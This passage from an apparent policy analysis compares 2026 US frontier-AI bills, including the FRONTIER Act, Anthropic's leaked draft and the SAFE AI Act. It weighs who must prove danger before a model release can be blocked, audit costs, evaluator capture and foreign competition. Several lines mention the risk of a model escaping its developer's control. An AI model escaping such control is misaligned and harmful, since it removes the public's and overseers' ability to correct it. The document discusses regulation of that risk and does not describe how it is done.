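Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill covered anyone who had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years had heavier duties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They had to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an independent audit every year.

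Licensed verifiers would have carried out the audits. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then have issued an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace* called the proposal "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement power.

The developer in the example could have released the model. The reviewer found a bad argument but no imminent catastrophe, so it would have had nothing to refer under the 72-hour rule, and an annual audit might have come months after the launch.

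Trahan's revised version keeps independent verification and a power to block dangerous models. Unlike the July bill, it would not override stronger state laws. But it still sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer with a poor safety argument would not be violating one. To block a release, the government would have to decide that the model was dangerous, and the invented model would probably still be released.

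This is the revised bill's main weakness for people who want government to set the bar. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen say that any federal law must at least include mandatory standards set by government, "not AI companies".

### Anthropic's draft and the burden on government

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would also have to meet the size threshold for a catastrophic risk in California's law and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

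Commerce would have to petition a federal court for an order blocking a release and make a detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

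The invented model would therefore be on sale unless Commerce could prove something that nobody knows. Commerce might struggle to stop even a model with alarming test results. In the 1,000-model example, a model that sets off an alarm has a 52.6% chance of being dangerous. If the court required only that danger be more likely than not, Commerce would barely win, and it would lose under any much stricter standard. It would also have to show that the harm was imminent, which is difficult when the danger is that an unknown person might someday misuse the model.

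Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism that the draft placed "too high a burden of proof on Commerce". In his reply, which Mowshowitz quotes, he said the power to halt a model is substantial, the law should guard against its abuse, and courts should apply a meaningful standard. But he agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials could never use the power when needed. He compared the plan to emergency rules for workplace safety and chemicals.

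Mowshowitz points out that workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. This speeds up the court, but officials must still show the danger. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down first and argue later, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo.

Whether a model can be released while a court hears the case can matter more than which side wins. Suppose a model has a useful life of a year and a court can settle the question in a month. Blocking a safe model for that month loses a twelfth of its benefit B. Even if a dangerous release would do only five times as much harm as a safe one does good, a block would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded about 1.6%. After an unclear result, that chance is 9%. This calculation assumes that the hearing can settle the question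 and that the harm would otherwise happen before it did. If the evidence is still unclear after a month, the court again needs a rule for which side loses.

The Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models, so the company has reason to fear a government that can block first. Hashim thinks the draft was written by a company protecting itself from a capricious executive branch. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thinks it would probably make a blocking order harder to get than it is now. Cimino said the government would keep its export controls and national security powers, and he promised to revise the language on state laws.

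A power to block can therefore come with almost any burden of proof:

| Proposal | What someone must show | If nobody acts | Who can say no | The invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer must win the regulator's approval | No release | The regulator | Held back, unless the standard is low |
| SAFE AI Act, first 18 months | The Commerce Secretary must identify a serious and immediate danger | Release | The Secretary | Released |
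| SAFE AI Act, afterwards | The model must meet government standards | The model waits for government tests | The Secretary | Depends on how officials write the standards |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government must conclude that the model is dangerous | Release | The government | Probably released |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce must prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court | Release | A federal court | Released |

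### Objections to government approval

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the government already has relevant expertise in its standards institute, national laboratories, and health and security agencies, though many people doubt that officials know enough to judge a frontier model. It proposes that these bodies agree on hazard levels for AI within six months, similar to the levels other agencies have set for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. That timetable looks optimistic because, according to the same document, there is no comparable way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous.

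Money is less of an obstacle. A predecessor of the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). METR's November assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year of work. A regulator that wanted five assessments of that depth for each of 20 models would need about 50 specialists, though it might struggle to compete with AI companies to hire them.

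Approval would still take time. Government evaluators who followed a model through development, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could do much of their work before the planned launch date, but not all of it, because the final model might behave differently from earlier versions. A regulator could also set deadlines for itself, as long as missing one did not count as approval.

Evaluators may come to serve the companies they check. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects such auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Licensing auditors, as the July FRONTIER Act proposed, would let officials remove the worst ones, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the rest.

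Government evaluators would not depend on developers for fees, but they could grow close to the developers' staff they worked with every day. Their superiors could also use approval to reward or punish a company, though courts and published reasons offer some protection against this. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have let state attorneys general enforce it, so that a federal government unwilling to act would not be "a single point of failure".

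An American law would have limited reach abroad. The July FRONTIER Act covered companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which could include a foreign developer that sold its model to Americans. But officials could do little about a foreign laboratory that published its model's weights for anyone to download. If such a laboratory matched the refused American model six months later, refusal would only delay the risk of misuse. If the yearly chance of an attack through misuse were 1%, that delay would avoid about half a percentage point of risk. Refusal would do more to reduce the risk of the American model escaping control, because a foreign model would add to that risk rather than replace it.

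A licence could, however, stop American developers from publishing a model's weights before anyone downloads them, which is the only time stopping them works. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce might win its case after thousands of people had downloaded the model.

Requiring approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act answered that it reserved its heavier duties for developers with very large budgets. One supporter said in a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that this would let smaller innovators build new technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". If a review cost $20 million, it would add at most 2% to the $1 billion such a company had already spent.

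The delay could hurt a newcomer more than the fee would. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra while it kept selling other new models, but a company with only one model would have nothing to sell while it waited. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by reviewing a company's first model quickly, though it should not accept a weaker safety argument for that model.

Large developers have not consistently wanted this protection. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2026, Anthropic drafted a bill that would not require developers to have a licence and would make the government go to court.
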